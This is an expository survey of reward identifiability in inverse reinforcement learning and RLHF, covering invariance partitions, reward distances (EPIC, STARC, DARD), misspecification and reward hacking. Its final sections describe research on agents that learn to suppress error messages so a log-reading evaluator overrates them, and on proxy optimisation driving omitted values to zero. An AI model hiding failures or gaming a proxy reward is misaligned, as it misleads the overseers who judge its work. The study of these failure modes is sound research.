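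In this theorem, the size of an error in the weights depends on how much it changes the agent's behaviour. An error that leaves the distribution of trajectories unchanged counts as zero, and no number of demonstrations will correct it. On the chessboard without the option to stay, for example, a feature that records only the colour of the square can have any weight. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the weight changes that have no effect on this distribution are the same whatever the true weights are, so an observer can find them before knowing the reward. If there are any, the $1/n$ rate applies only to the part of the error that affects behaviour.

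Cao and colleagues' results also cover environments with infinitely many states and actions, such as the positions and motor forces of a robot. A continuous state makes the ambiguity infinite-dimensional unless the observer restricts the reward. They work out a simple case in which the state and the action are single numbers, the state responds linearly to the action with random noise, and the reward is quadratic. The unknown value function is then quadratic too, which leaves only two free numbers besides the constant. A second discount factor is enough to determine them if the action shifts the state.

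### Two opposite effects of features

Cao and colleagues remark that many modern methods replace the state with a set of features, and that this "does not significantly change the problem considered". Whether this is right depends on how the features are used. The reward is easier to identify if the observer sees the whole state and assumes that the reward is built from a few features, but it can be harder to identify if the observer sees only the features.

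#### Restricting the reward

Each assumption about the form of the reward removes candidates. Shehab and colleagues showed in a 2024 paper that the remaining rewards are those that both explain the behaviour and fit the assumed form. A list of known features can therefore only reduce the ambiguity.

A common assumption is that the reward depends on the state but not on the action. Subtracting the formula for $f$ for one action from the formula for another then gives

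$$\lambda \bigl[\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(b \mid s)\bigr] = \gamma \sum_{s'} \bigl[P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,b)\bigr] v(s').$$

Only $v$ is unknown, and there are usually more equations than unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that such a reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when constant functions are the only functions whose average next value, in each state, is the same for every action. When actions have certain outcomes, call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, and extend this along chains. The reward is identifiable if all states are linked. The two states in the two-state environment are linked because the agent can reach both from state 1. On the chessboard without the option to stay, no white square is linked to a black one. Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine had given a similar condition in 2018, but without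 stating which actions the agent needs. With only one action, for instance, the reward cannot be inferred from behaviour, however well the states are linked.

Cao and colleagues' own result goes against their remark. Without the assumption, demonstrations from one agent leave one number undetermined for every state, but the assumption may reduce this to a single constant.

Rolland and colleagues extend their rank test to rewards that are weighted sums of known features. If no weighted sum of the features is constant, the observer can recover the reward exactly, including the constant. They illustrate this with a model of a firm that decides how much to invest. Its state consists of its capital and an exogenous productivity level, which the firm cannot influence, with 20 possible values for each. Because productivity is exogenous, the reward is not identifiable without further assumptions,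 and for two versions of the model the rank was only 552 instead of 799. The true reward is the firm's output plus its remaining capital minus its investment. Given these three quantities as features, Rolland and colleagues recovered the weights 1, 1 and −1 exactly. The features rule out the invisible bonuses because no weighted sum of them depends on productivity alone.

This gain depends on the assumption being correct. For the 50–50 policy in the two-state environment, the only action-independent rewards that fit are constant, so the observer predicts that the agent will move half the time in the changed environment. If the agent's true reward is the one in the second row of the table, it will move 71% of the time. The data sometimes reveal such a mistake, because the equations for $v$ have no solution and no reward of the assumed form fits. Here the equations do have a solution, so the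 observer gets a unique answer that fits the data perfectly but leads to a wrong prediction.

#### Seeing only some features

Now suppose the reward can take any form but the agent sees more than the observer. A commuter chooses every morning between driving and cycling. The reward for driving is 4 higher than for cycling on wet days and 4 lower on dry days. Half the days are wet, at random, and the records don't include the weather. With $\lambda = 1$, the commuter drives on 98% of wet days and 2% of dry ones, so the records look like tosses of a fair coin.

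An observer who fits a reward to these records will conclude that the commuter is indifferent. The fit is perfect, so more records will not improve it. But suppose the city starts paying drivers a subsidy worth 2 a day. An indifferent commuter would then drive on $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88%, of days. The real commuter would drive on nearly all wet days, as before, and on 12% of dry days, or 56% of days overall. The observer overestimated the effect of the subsidy because they mistook strong preferences that depend on the weather for weak ones.

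An omission is harmless if grouping the states by their features gives a bisimulation. The agent then acts the same way in every state of a group, everything above applies to the groups, and the remark of Cao and colleagues is correct.

The random shocks in the economists' models are harmless too. By Kang's equivalence, independent Gumbel shocks of the right scale look like the agent's own randomness, so they don't distort the inferred reward. A nonzero average shock raises or lowers all action values equally and changes no choice. Predictions for new transition probabilities are also correct, as long as the distribution of the shocks stays the same. The weather also varies randomly and independently from day to day, but it has only two values and a large effect, so its effect is distributed very differently from a Gumbel shock.

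Hidden variables that persist cause further problems, but they can also be detected. If wet and dry spells last for weeks, the commuter drives for weeks and then cycles for weeks. A policy that depends only on the visible state could not produce such runs, so an observer who looks at the order of the choices can tell that the state is missing a variable. An observer who only counts the choices will again infer indifference. The problem is worse if the hidden variable also affects where actions lead, because the estimated transition probabilities then depend on the agent's behaviour, as in any approximately merged MDP. The reward formula uses these estimates, so an agent that changes its habits may appear to have changed its preferences.

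The formula produces a reward for every policy with positive probabilities and every set of transition probabilities, including averages over hidden states, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the features are sufficient. A second environment provides a check, because a reward that fits both may not exist. The subsidy provides this check in the commuter example, since no reward based on the recorded features gives 50% without it and 56% with it when $\lambda = 1$.

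## Comparing kinds of reward data by the ambiguity they leave, 2020 to 2026

Someone who wants to learn a reward can watch an agent act or ask people to compare trajectories. In their 2022 paper on invariance, Skalse and colleagues give a way to compare such data sources before collecting any data.

A data source can be modeled as a function $f$ that takes a reward $R$ and returns what unlimited data from that source would show, such as a policy or a complete ranking of trajectories. Two rewards belong to the same group if $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, which means that data from the source can never distinguish them. The division of all rewards into these groups is called the source's invariance partition, and it describes the ambiguity the source leaves.

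A use of the reward, such as finding the optimal policies, is a function $g$ too. It tolerates the ambiguity of the source if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2) \quad \text{for all } R_1, R_2,$$

so that every reward in a group gives the same answer. If $g$ is a second data source, the same condition means that $f$ is at least as informative as $g$, because each group of $f$ lies inside a group of $g$. This is always the case when we can compute the data of $g$ from the data of $f$.

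### The groups for each source

Skalse and colleagues describe the groups by listing the changes to a reward that leave the data the same. These include potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and redistribution. Redistribution changes $R(s,a,s')$ for different next states $s'$ but keeps the average for each state and action. For instance, if an action leads to a reward of 3 or 0 with equal probability, redistribution can replace these with 2 and 1. It can also give any reward to an impossible transition.

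There are two kinds of softmax demonstrator. A Boltzmann-rational agent applies the softmax rule to the optimal action values, as if it would make no more mistakes after the current step. An entropy-regularised agent (maximum-entropy, in much of the literature) uses values that allow for its own later randomness. For comparisons, the usual model of noise is

$$\Pr(\text{prefer } \zeta_2 \text{ to } \zeta_1) = \frac{e^{\beta G(\zeta_2)}}{e^{\beta G(\zeta_1)} + e^{\beta G(\zeta_2)}},$$

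where $G$ is the return and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. People may compare whole trajectories or fragments of any length. If the agent can reach every state, the groups are as follows.

| Data source | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | New rewards for impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | The same, and potential shaping with equal potentials in all starting states |
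| Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised policy | Any potential shaping, and redistribution |
| Optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions in every state |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | New rewards for impossible transitions, and positive scaling; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least positive scaling and the changes in the second row; the full list is unknown |

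The row for optimal policies assumes that the agent sometimes takes each optimal action. Without this assumption, the zero reward would again fit any behaviour.

The first four rows run from most to least informative. Noisy comparisons of fragments reveal the reward of every possible transition, because people can compare a single transition with an empty fragment, whose return is 0. With $\beta = 1$, a transition that people prefer to the empty fragment 88% of the time has a reward of $\log(0.88/0.12)$, or about 2. Comparisons of whole trajectories have no such zero point, so they reveal only differences in return. These differences determine how much better one action is than another, and therefore the softmax policy. The softmax policy and the transition probabilities together determine the optimal actions.

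### One comparison in full

Noiseless comparisons don't fit into this sequence. To see why, consider an agent that makes a single choice. "Safe" leads to a fixed reward, and "gamble" leads to a win or a loss with equal probability. All later rewards are zero. Here are four possible rewards, with $\beta = 1$ for the noisy comparisons and the softmax policy:

| Reward | Safe, win, loss | Noiseless order | People prefer win to safe | People prefer safe to loss | Softmax agent gambles | Best action |
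|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 0 | win, safe, loss | 88% | 73% | 62% | Gamble |
| B | 2, 3, 0 | win, safe, loss | 73% | 88% | 38% | Safe |
| C | 1, 2, 1 | win, then safe and loss tied | 73% | 50% | 62% | Gamble |
| D | 1, 10, 0 | win, safe, loss | 99.99% | 73% | 98% | Gamble |

Rewards A and B give the same order under noiseless comparisons but different softmax policies, while A and C give the same softmax policy but different orders. The two sources are therefore incomparable, meaning neither is at least as informative as the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two incomparable sources always leaves less ambiguity than either leaves alone. Here the order and the softmax policy together separate all four rewards.

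The noisy comparisons separate all four on their own. People who make mistakes reveal more than people who don't, because the frequency of their mistakes shows how far apart two returns are. This depends on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair compared many times. If people chose wrongly 10% of the time however large the difference, their answers would reveal only the order of the returns.

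Nearly any of these sources is enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment, because the groups of rewards that share optimal policies are so large. Noiseless comparisons are the exception, because rewards A and B have different best actions and no number of perfect rankings can show which is correct.

### Using the reward in a changed environment

The conclusion is very different if the transition probabilities change. Let $P_1$ be the old probabilities and $P_2$ the new ones, and choose any number $L(s,a)$ for each state and action. Skalse and colleagues prove that for every reward $R_1$ there is a reward $R_2$ with two properties:

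1. $R_2$ differs from $R_1$ only by redistribution under $P_1$.
2. Under $P_2$, the average of $R_2(s,a,s')$ over next states is exactly $L(s,a)$, for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed.

In the proof, the rewards for each such state and action have to satisfy two linear equations, one with the old probabilities as coefficients and one with the new. The equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

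If the chance of winning the gamble rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the value of gambling under reward A rises from 1.5 to 1.8. A reward of −56 for a win and 59 for a loss also averages 1.5 under the old probabilities, so it explains every demonstration equally well, but it averages −10 under the new ones.

The rewards have to be this extreme because the probabilities change only slightly, so limiting the size of the rewards helps. If rewards must lie between −10 and 10, the worst case is −7 for a win and 10 for a loss, which averages −0.2. This is still below the safe reward of 1, so the learner would choose wrongly.

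The theorem covers every source that one can compute from the action values, including all three kinds of demonstration. It doesn't cover noisy comparisons of fragments, which determine the reward of each transition that was possible when people made the comparisons. It also requires rewards that depend on the next state. If rewards depend only on the state and action, redistribution is impossible, but potential shaping remains, and it was enough to change the prediction in the two-state environment.

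### Measuring how different two rewards are

A reward is either in a group or not, but a learned reward is usually only close to the right one. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that testing a learned reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does can mislead in both directions. The training may fail even though the reward is right. A wrong reward can also pass the test. Suppose a user prefers outcome X to Y and Y to Z, but the learned reward ranks them X, Z, Y. The agent goes to X and passes, but if X later becomes unavailable, it will go to Z instead of Y.

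#### EPIC

Their alternative, EPIC, compares the rewards directly. It first removes any potential shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr].$$

$S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn independently from fixed distributions. Raising the potential of $s$ lowers $R(s,a,s')$ and the average $\mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')]$ by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The other terms cancel changes in the potential of $s'$ and constant shifts in the same way. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't change when either reward is multiplied by a positive constant.

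EPIC makes no use of the transition probabilities, so its guarantee holds for any of them. An agent that follows an optimal policy for $R_2$ instead of one for $R_1$ loses at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_1 \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)$$

in expected return under $R_1$. $K$ limits how much more often the two policies make any transition than it occurs in the coverage distribution. The bound is loose. With four states, two actions and uniform coverage, $K$ can be as large as 32, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the factor in front of the distance is then 5,120 times the size of the reward.

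Gleave and colleagues note that no distance could provide a matching lower bound for all environments, because even very different rewards cause no loss in an environment where the agent's actions make no difference.

#### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC's bound compares the loss with the size of the reward. They want to compare it with the gap between the best and worst policies, which can be far smaller. Their family of distances uses the transition probabilities of one environment. A typical member works as follows:

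1. Fix any policy $\pi$, and replace $R(s,a,s')$ by the average of $R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')$ over next states $S'$. This removes both potential shaping and redistribution.
2. Divide the result by its size, unless it is zero.
3. Take the ordinary distance between the two results.

If $\pi$ chooses each action half the time in the gamble example, reward A becomes −0.25 for safe and 0.25 for gambling, and D becomes −2 and 2. Dividing each reward by its size makes the two identical, so A and D are at distance 0. A and C are also at distance 0, and B is at the maximum distance from all three.

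A STARC distance between two rewards is 0 exactly when the rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate (2022) had already proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this happens exactly when the rewards differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling and redistribution.

Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the expected return of $\pi$ under $R_i$, and suppose $R_2$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$. Then

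$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\bigl(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\bigr)\,d(R_1,R_2),$$

where the constant $U$ doesn't depend on the rewards. There is a lower bound too. For any two rewards, some pair of policies that meets the condition loses at least $L$ times the same product, for a positive constant $L$. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. EPIC has neither.

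The choice between EPIC and STARC depends on whether the odds may change. If they may, EPIC is right to give A and C a positive distance. With a 20% chance of winning, for example, gambling averages 0.6 under A and 1.2 under C, so it is the better choice only under C. STARC's distance of 0 is correct only for the original odds. But EPIC also gives a positive distance to some pairs of rewards that always rank policies the same way. In an example from Skalse and Abate, the first reward is given for only one action in one state and is 1 or 0.5 depending on the next state, while the second swaps the two numbers. Under either reward, a policy is better the more often it takes that action, whatever the transition probabilities are.

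A third distance, DARD, uses the transition probabilities but removes only potential shaping. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) introduced it because EPIC evaluates a learned reward on transitions unlike those the reward was trained on, where its values may be wrong. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. The correlation with the loss from optimising the wrong reward was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. Changing how STARC measures size raised its correlation to 0.873, while one such change to EPIC lowered EPIC's to 0.052.

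In environments too large for exact calculation, estimated distances can be far off. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated STARC distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when the true distance is 0. The estimates were still in the right order, with 1.26 for a similar reward, 1.38 for a random one and 1.71 for the opposite one.

### Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

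So far we have assumed that the learner knows how the data depend on the reward. Skalse and Abate study what happens when the learner assumes one model of the demonstrator but the demonstrations come from another. They call the assumed model robust to this error if every reward that fits the data is equivalent to the true one. Equivalent can mean either that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or that they rank all policies in the same order.

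| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any demonstrator that tries every action and takes the optimal ones most often | A wrong $\beta$ only |
| Entropy-regularised | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

Suppose three options are worth 3, 1 and 0, and a person picks them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will identify the best option but rank the worst above the middle one. This error matters only if the best option becomes unavailable. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour does worse, because it infers that all three options are equally good from the fact that the person sometimes picks each of them.

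None of the models is robust to a wrong discount factor, except in environments where actions don't affect the next state. For example, suppose a person can take a reward of 1 now or wait one step for a reward of 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, waiting is worth 1.8, and a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ waits 69% of the time. A learner that assumes $\gamma = 0.5$ can explain this with a reward of 0 for not waiting, 2.8 for deciding to wait and −4 one step later, since $2.8 - 0.5 \times 4 = 0.8$. With the correct discount factor, that reward makes waiting worth −0.8, so maximizing it means not waiting, which is the opposite of what the person prefers.

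The same is true of wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove both results for any model whose predicted behaviour does not change under potential shaping or redistribution, which probably includes most models that anyone will propose. They find the result for discount factors surprising, because researchers often choose $\gamma$ arbitrarily. But both results use exact equivalence as the standard, and they expect small errors in $\gamma$ to do little damage. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), examines how much damage such errors do.

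### Rewards that never disagree

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that a learned reward can rarely be less detailed than the true one without ranking some pair of policies in the opposite order. The paper calls two rewards hackable if, for some pair of policies, the first policy has strictly higher value than the second under one reward and strictly lower value under the other. A reward is trivial if it gives all policies the same value.

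Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every policy with nearly the same action probabilities. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable on such a set, they rank all its policies identically.

A policy's value is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the reward times the discounted visit count. Small changes to the policy can shift these counts in every direction that the environment allows. Each reward function has one direction in which value rises fastest. Unless two reward functions share that direction, some small shift raises the value under one and lowers it under the other.

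The problem remains even if we consider only good policies, because the set of policies within any fixed distance of optimal contains an open set. The set of nearly deterministic policies does too.

#### Dropping a feature

A reward that omits a feature is therefore unhackable only if it is trivial or if the feature never affected the ranking of policies. A bonus for sunshine is safe to omit because no action can influence the sunshine, but a penalty for breaking a vase is not. In the two-route example, both routes score the same under a reward that counts only the goal. If the careful agent hesitates for one step 10% of the time, the route that breaks the vase scores higher under the goal-only reward, while the careful agent still scores higher under the true reward.

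With finitely many policies, a reward can differ more from the true one without contradicting how it ranks them. For example, suppose a robot may clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a reward that counts only the attic and bedroom never contradicts the true one. A reward that counts only the attic does, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. If the robot can also act at random, even the two-room reward contradicts the true one, because it scores cleaning the attic half the time above always cleaning the kitchen, which is truly worth twice as much.

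In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite set of policies has some non-trivial, non-equivalent reward that never contradicts the true one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem's conditions to require that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. It also proves a similar impossibility result for agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment, but without the exception for finite sets.

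Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. Two rewards are hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite order, however small the difference and even if training would never find the pair. For example, they note that a reward for washing dishes might undervalue solving climate change, but this hardly matters because an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change by accident. They suggest counting only disagreements above some size. A STARC distance serves a similar purpose because it bounds how much true value an agent can lose by following the wrong reward.

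### Choosing robustly among the remaining rewards

If the data leave several rewards that disagree, the framework of Skalse and colleagues classifies the intended use as unsafe but does not show how much is at stake. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure the stakes. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of rewards that fit all the feedback, and let $\ell(r,x)$ be the loss from choosing $x$ if the true reward is $r$. They choose the $x$ that achieves

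$$I = \min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \ell(r,x).$$

The number $I$ is the smallest loss that anyone can guarantee with this feedback. Most existing methods instead pick an arbitrary reward from $\mathcal{R}$ and treat it as the true reward.

Suppose the rewards in the earlier gamble now lie between 0 and 1, and noiseless comparisons have shown that a win is at least as good as the safe option, which is at least as good as a loss. The advantage of gambling over the safe option can then be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, so the robust estimate is the midpoint, 0, with a worst-case error of 0.5. If we also have a demonstration by somebody who always gambles and whom we trust to be within 0.1 of optimal, the range shrinks to −0.1 to 0.5. The robust estimate becomes 0.2, and the worst-case error falls to 0.3.

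The answer changes if the learner has to act on the same feedback. Its best choice is then to gamble with probability 5/6, which limits its average loss to 0.083 whether the true advantage is 0.5 or −0.1.

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one policy is than another. It accepts demonstrations with a known limit on their suboptimality, and noiseless comparisons of trajectories or policies. It finds the largest and smallest differences in value consistent with the feedback, then returns their midpoint as the estimate and half the gap between them as the worst-case error. With high probability, the estimate's actual error is at most $I + \varepsilon$, and the reported worst-case error is within $\varepsilon$ of $I$.

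For tasks with $H$ steps, the guarantee requires on the order of $|S||A|H^5/(\varepsilon^2\xi^2)$ demonstrations from each policy involved, apart from logarithmic factors. The margin $\xi$ is the amount by which at least one reward must satisfy all the feedback. With 12 states, three actions, five steps and $\varepsilon = \xi = 0.1$, this expression is about 1.1 billion, so the bound shows that the number of demonstrations grows polynomially but is no guide to a practical sample size. The margin also excludes demonstrations known to be exactly optimal, because no reward can make a policy better than optimal.

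Their experiment is exactly this size, although it uses the true policies and transition probabilities instead of estimates. A simulated person, Alice, values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2, and prefers keeping right on a road to keeping left by 0.39. Six pieces of feedback were consistent with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returned 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82, while an arbitrary reward from the set could have been wrong by up to 1.64. The actual error was only 0.19, but the range includes both negative and positive values, so the feedback did not establish which policy Alice prefers. No method of choosing among the candidate rewards can settle that, and Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback in such cases.

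The guarantee also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates. One mistaken comparison can exclude it, for instance if the person comparing two trajectories saw only part of each. The true error can then exceed the reported worst case.

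## Feedback from people who see only some features, 2020 to 2026

A person who compares two trajectories often sees only a log, a video or a final answer. The comparisons then reflect what the person saw or guessed, and a reward learned from them may leave out something the person cares about. A learner can sometimes correct for this if it has access to what the person saw.

### When a reward omits something people value

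*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes that a person values. The person prefers more of every attribute, but all of them use up a limited resource. A robot receives a reward that counts only some of the attributes, and it raises that reward step by step as far as it can.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. The designer rewards the system only for revenue and engagement. As the system raises these two evenly, the total grows to a maximum of 20, when all four attributes are at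 5. But the reward can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at 7.07 and the other two are at 0. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles in some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further and use the freed resource to raise an attribute that its reward includes. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the person's loss can exceed any limit, provided that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can satisfy this condition. For example, suppose the person values two attributes at $-e^{-a} - e^{-b}$, where $a + b$ cannot exceed 0. At $a = b = 0$ the value is −2. A robot rewarded only for $a$ might go to $a = 10$ and $b = -10$, where the value is about −22,000. If the person instead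 valued the sum $a + b$, the same move would not change the value.

Skalse and colleagues showed that omitting a feature nearly always reverses the order of some policies. A theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* adds a condition under which the loss from such a reversal has no limit. The theorem describes the result of unlimited optimisation, though, and a real system may stop long before that. The paper's 2020 NeurIPS meta-review records a doubt about whether the results apply to current real-world settings.

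The paper also describes two remedies. The first applies if the robot can keep the omitted attributes fixed, since every gain in its reward is then a real gain. In the second, the person keeps changing the reward so that it counts the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource. In the recommendation example, these are revenue and engagement at first, because they start low and raising a low number adds less to the sum of squares than raising a high one. When all four attributes reach 5, no choice of attributes is better than another, and the designer should switch the system off. The second remedy guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes no resources and moves slowly between updates, and the person sees the whole state at every update, including the attributes that the reward omits.

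### Judging an agent by its log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the people giving feedback never see the whole state. RLHF, a common way to train chatbots, fits a reward to people's comparisons and then trains a policy to maximise it. In the paper's model, the person sees observations instead of the trajectory, forms a belief about what happened, and judges by the average return under that belief.

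In one example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers, for a reward of 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Success has a reward of 10 and failure −5. The agent can also suppress error messages, which hides a failure and makes its reward −6. A person reads only the log, where a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and a hidden failure looks the same as stopping after the drivers. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and, when the log shows only the drivers, the person considers stopping and a hidden failure equally likely.

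| After installing the drivers, the agent | True average return | Average return as it looks to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Ordinary RLHF assumes that the person saw everything, so it learns the last column and trains the agent to hide its errors. This would not happen if the person thought the probability of a hidden failure was above 5/6.

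Suspicion can also do harm. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, which gives a return of 1. But a person who suspects a hidden failure with probability 0.9 estimates the return from stopping at −4.4. The agent therefore learns to try the installation and log the likely failure, for an average return of −2.5, because the person then doesn't suspect it of hiding a failure.

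Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that when each log depends only on what happened and RLHF produces a policy that isn't optimal, that policy shows at least one of the two behaviours compared with an optimal policy that RLHF would reject. A policy's apparent return is its true return plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. So if a policy seems better than the optimal one but is worse, people must overestimate it more or underestimate it less.

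Real evaluators have made such mistakes. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and they sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball.

#### What comparisons reveal when the beliefs are known

Suppose the learner knows exactly what the person believes after seeing each observation sequence. Let $B(\zeta \mid o)$ be the probability that the person gives to trajectory $\zeta$ after seeing observation sequence $o$, and let $B$ be the matrix of these probabilities, with one row per observation sequence. If the vector $G$ lists the return of every trajectory, $BG$ lists the return that the person expects given each observation sequence. The person's choices follow the usual model of noisy comparisons, with these expected returns in place of the true ones.

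The returns themselves come from a reward $R$. Let $\Gamma$ be the matrix that turns rewards into returns, so that $(\Gamma R)(\zeta) = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)$. We can now work out which other return functions $\tilde G$ would lead to the same choices:

1. The choice probability rises with the difference between the two expected returns, so unlimited comparisons determine all these differences. $\tilde G$ therefore fits exactly when $B\tilde G = BG + c$ for some constant $c$.
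2. Each row of $B$ sums to 1, so the average of a constant is that constant. Hence $B(\tilde G - G - c) = 0$. The set of all vectors that $B$ turns into zero is its kernel, $\ker B$, so $\tilde G - G - c$ is in $\ker B$.
3. $G$ and $\tilde G$ both come from rewards, and so does the constant. Their difference must therefore also be a return function that some reward can produce. The set of these is the image of $\Gamma$, written $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$.

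The comparisons thus determine the return up to a constant and an element of $\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$. This intersection, called the ambiguity, contains the changes to the return that average to zero under the person's belief, whatever the person observes.

Such changes are more serious than potential shaping, which adds the same amount to the return of every trajectory from a given starting state. The only constant in $\ker B$ is zero, so every nonzero element changes the difference in return between some pair of trajectories and can therefore change which policy is optimal.

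Feedback from a person with poor eyesight can still be unambiguous. Suppose there are two equally likely trajectories, and the person mistakes each for the other 10% of the time. If the person allows for this, they give the likelier trajectory a probability of 0.9 after either observation. The expected returns after the two observations then differ by 0.8 times the true difference, so the learner can recover the true difference by dividing by 0.8. If both trajectories always produce the same log, the learner has no such difference to work from. The matrix $B$ then has fewer rows than columns, so $\ker B$ contains a nonzero element.

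#### Two installations

In the CUDA example, the person's comparisons leave the reward dangerously ambiguous. Suppose that when the log reports a success, the person thinks it equally likely that the agent did or didn't suppress errors. The comparisons then determine only the average reward for the two kinds of success, which is 10. A reward of 0 for an ordinary success and 20 for one with errors suppressed is also consistent with the comparisons. With a 50% chance of success, this reward gives an average return of −1.5 for logging errors and 8 for hiding them. So even a learner that models the person's beliefs correctly may train the agent to hide errors.

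In the second example, two trajectories again produce the same log, but there is no ambiguity. The agent installs the programming language Python and can then try to install NumPy, a Python package. Installing NumPy successfully has a reward of 5, and failing has a reward of −1. By default the log shows only failures, so a success looks the same as stopping after Python. The agent can also ask for a detailed log, but the person dislikes reading it, so the reward for a success falls to 4.

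Three other logs each have only one explanation. The agent may stop at once, fail to install NumPy because Python is missing, or install Python and then fail to install NumPy. The return for stopping after Python equals

$$G(\text{Python, then failure}) + G(\text{stop at once}) - G(\text{failure without Python}),$$

because the rewards on the two sides add up to the same total. The comparisons therefore determine the return for stopping after Python, even though its own log is ambiguous. If the person thinks a silent success has probability 0.1, the ambiguous log looks 0.5 better than stopping, and the learner can divide by 0.1 to find the reward of 5. In terms of the theorem, $\ker B$ contains more than zero, but no reward can produce the other elements. The CUDA example has no such shortcut, because every log that could contain a success with errors suppressed could equally contain an ordinary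 one.

#### A test with a simulated person

Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated person whose choice probabilities they knew exactly. They fitted rewards to 28 pairs of trajectories, once with ordinary RLHF and once with the correct belief matrix, and then computed the best policy for each reward. Ten training runs all gave the same policy. "Loss" in the table is the true average return that the agent gives up.

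| Setting | Ambiguity left | Ordinary RLHF | Loss | RLHF with known beliefs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, suspicion 0.5 | Yes | Hides errors | 0.5 | Hides errors | 0.5 |
| CUDA, 10% success, suspicion 0.9 | Yes | Installs and logs errors | 3.5 | Stops after the drivers | 0 |
| NumPy, 50% success, trust 0.9 | No | Stops after Python | 2 | Installs with the default log | 0 |
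| NumPy, 50% success, trust 0.1 | No | Installs with the detailed log | 0.5 | Installs with the default log | 0 |

"Suspicion" is the probability the person assigns to a hidden failure, and "trust" is the probability they assign to a silent success. Modelling what the person sees led to the optimal policy in three of the four settings, while ordinary RLHF failed in all four. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck, because the theory allows other rewards that fit the comparisons. They also construct a case in which some rewards that fit the comparisons lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF does.

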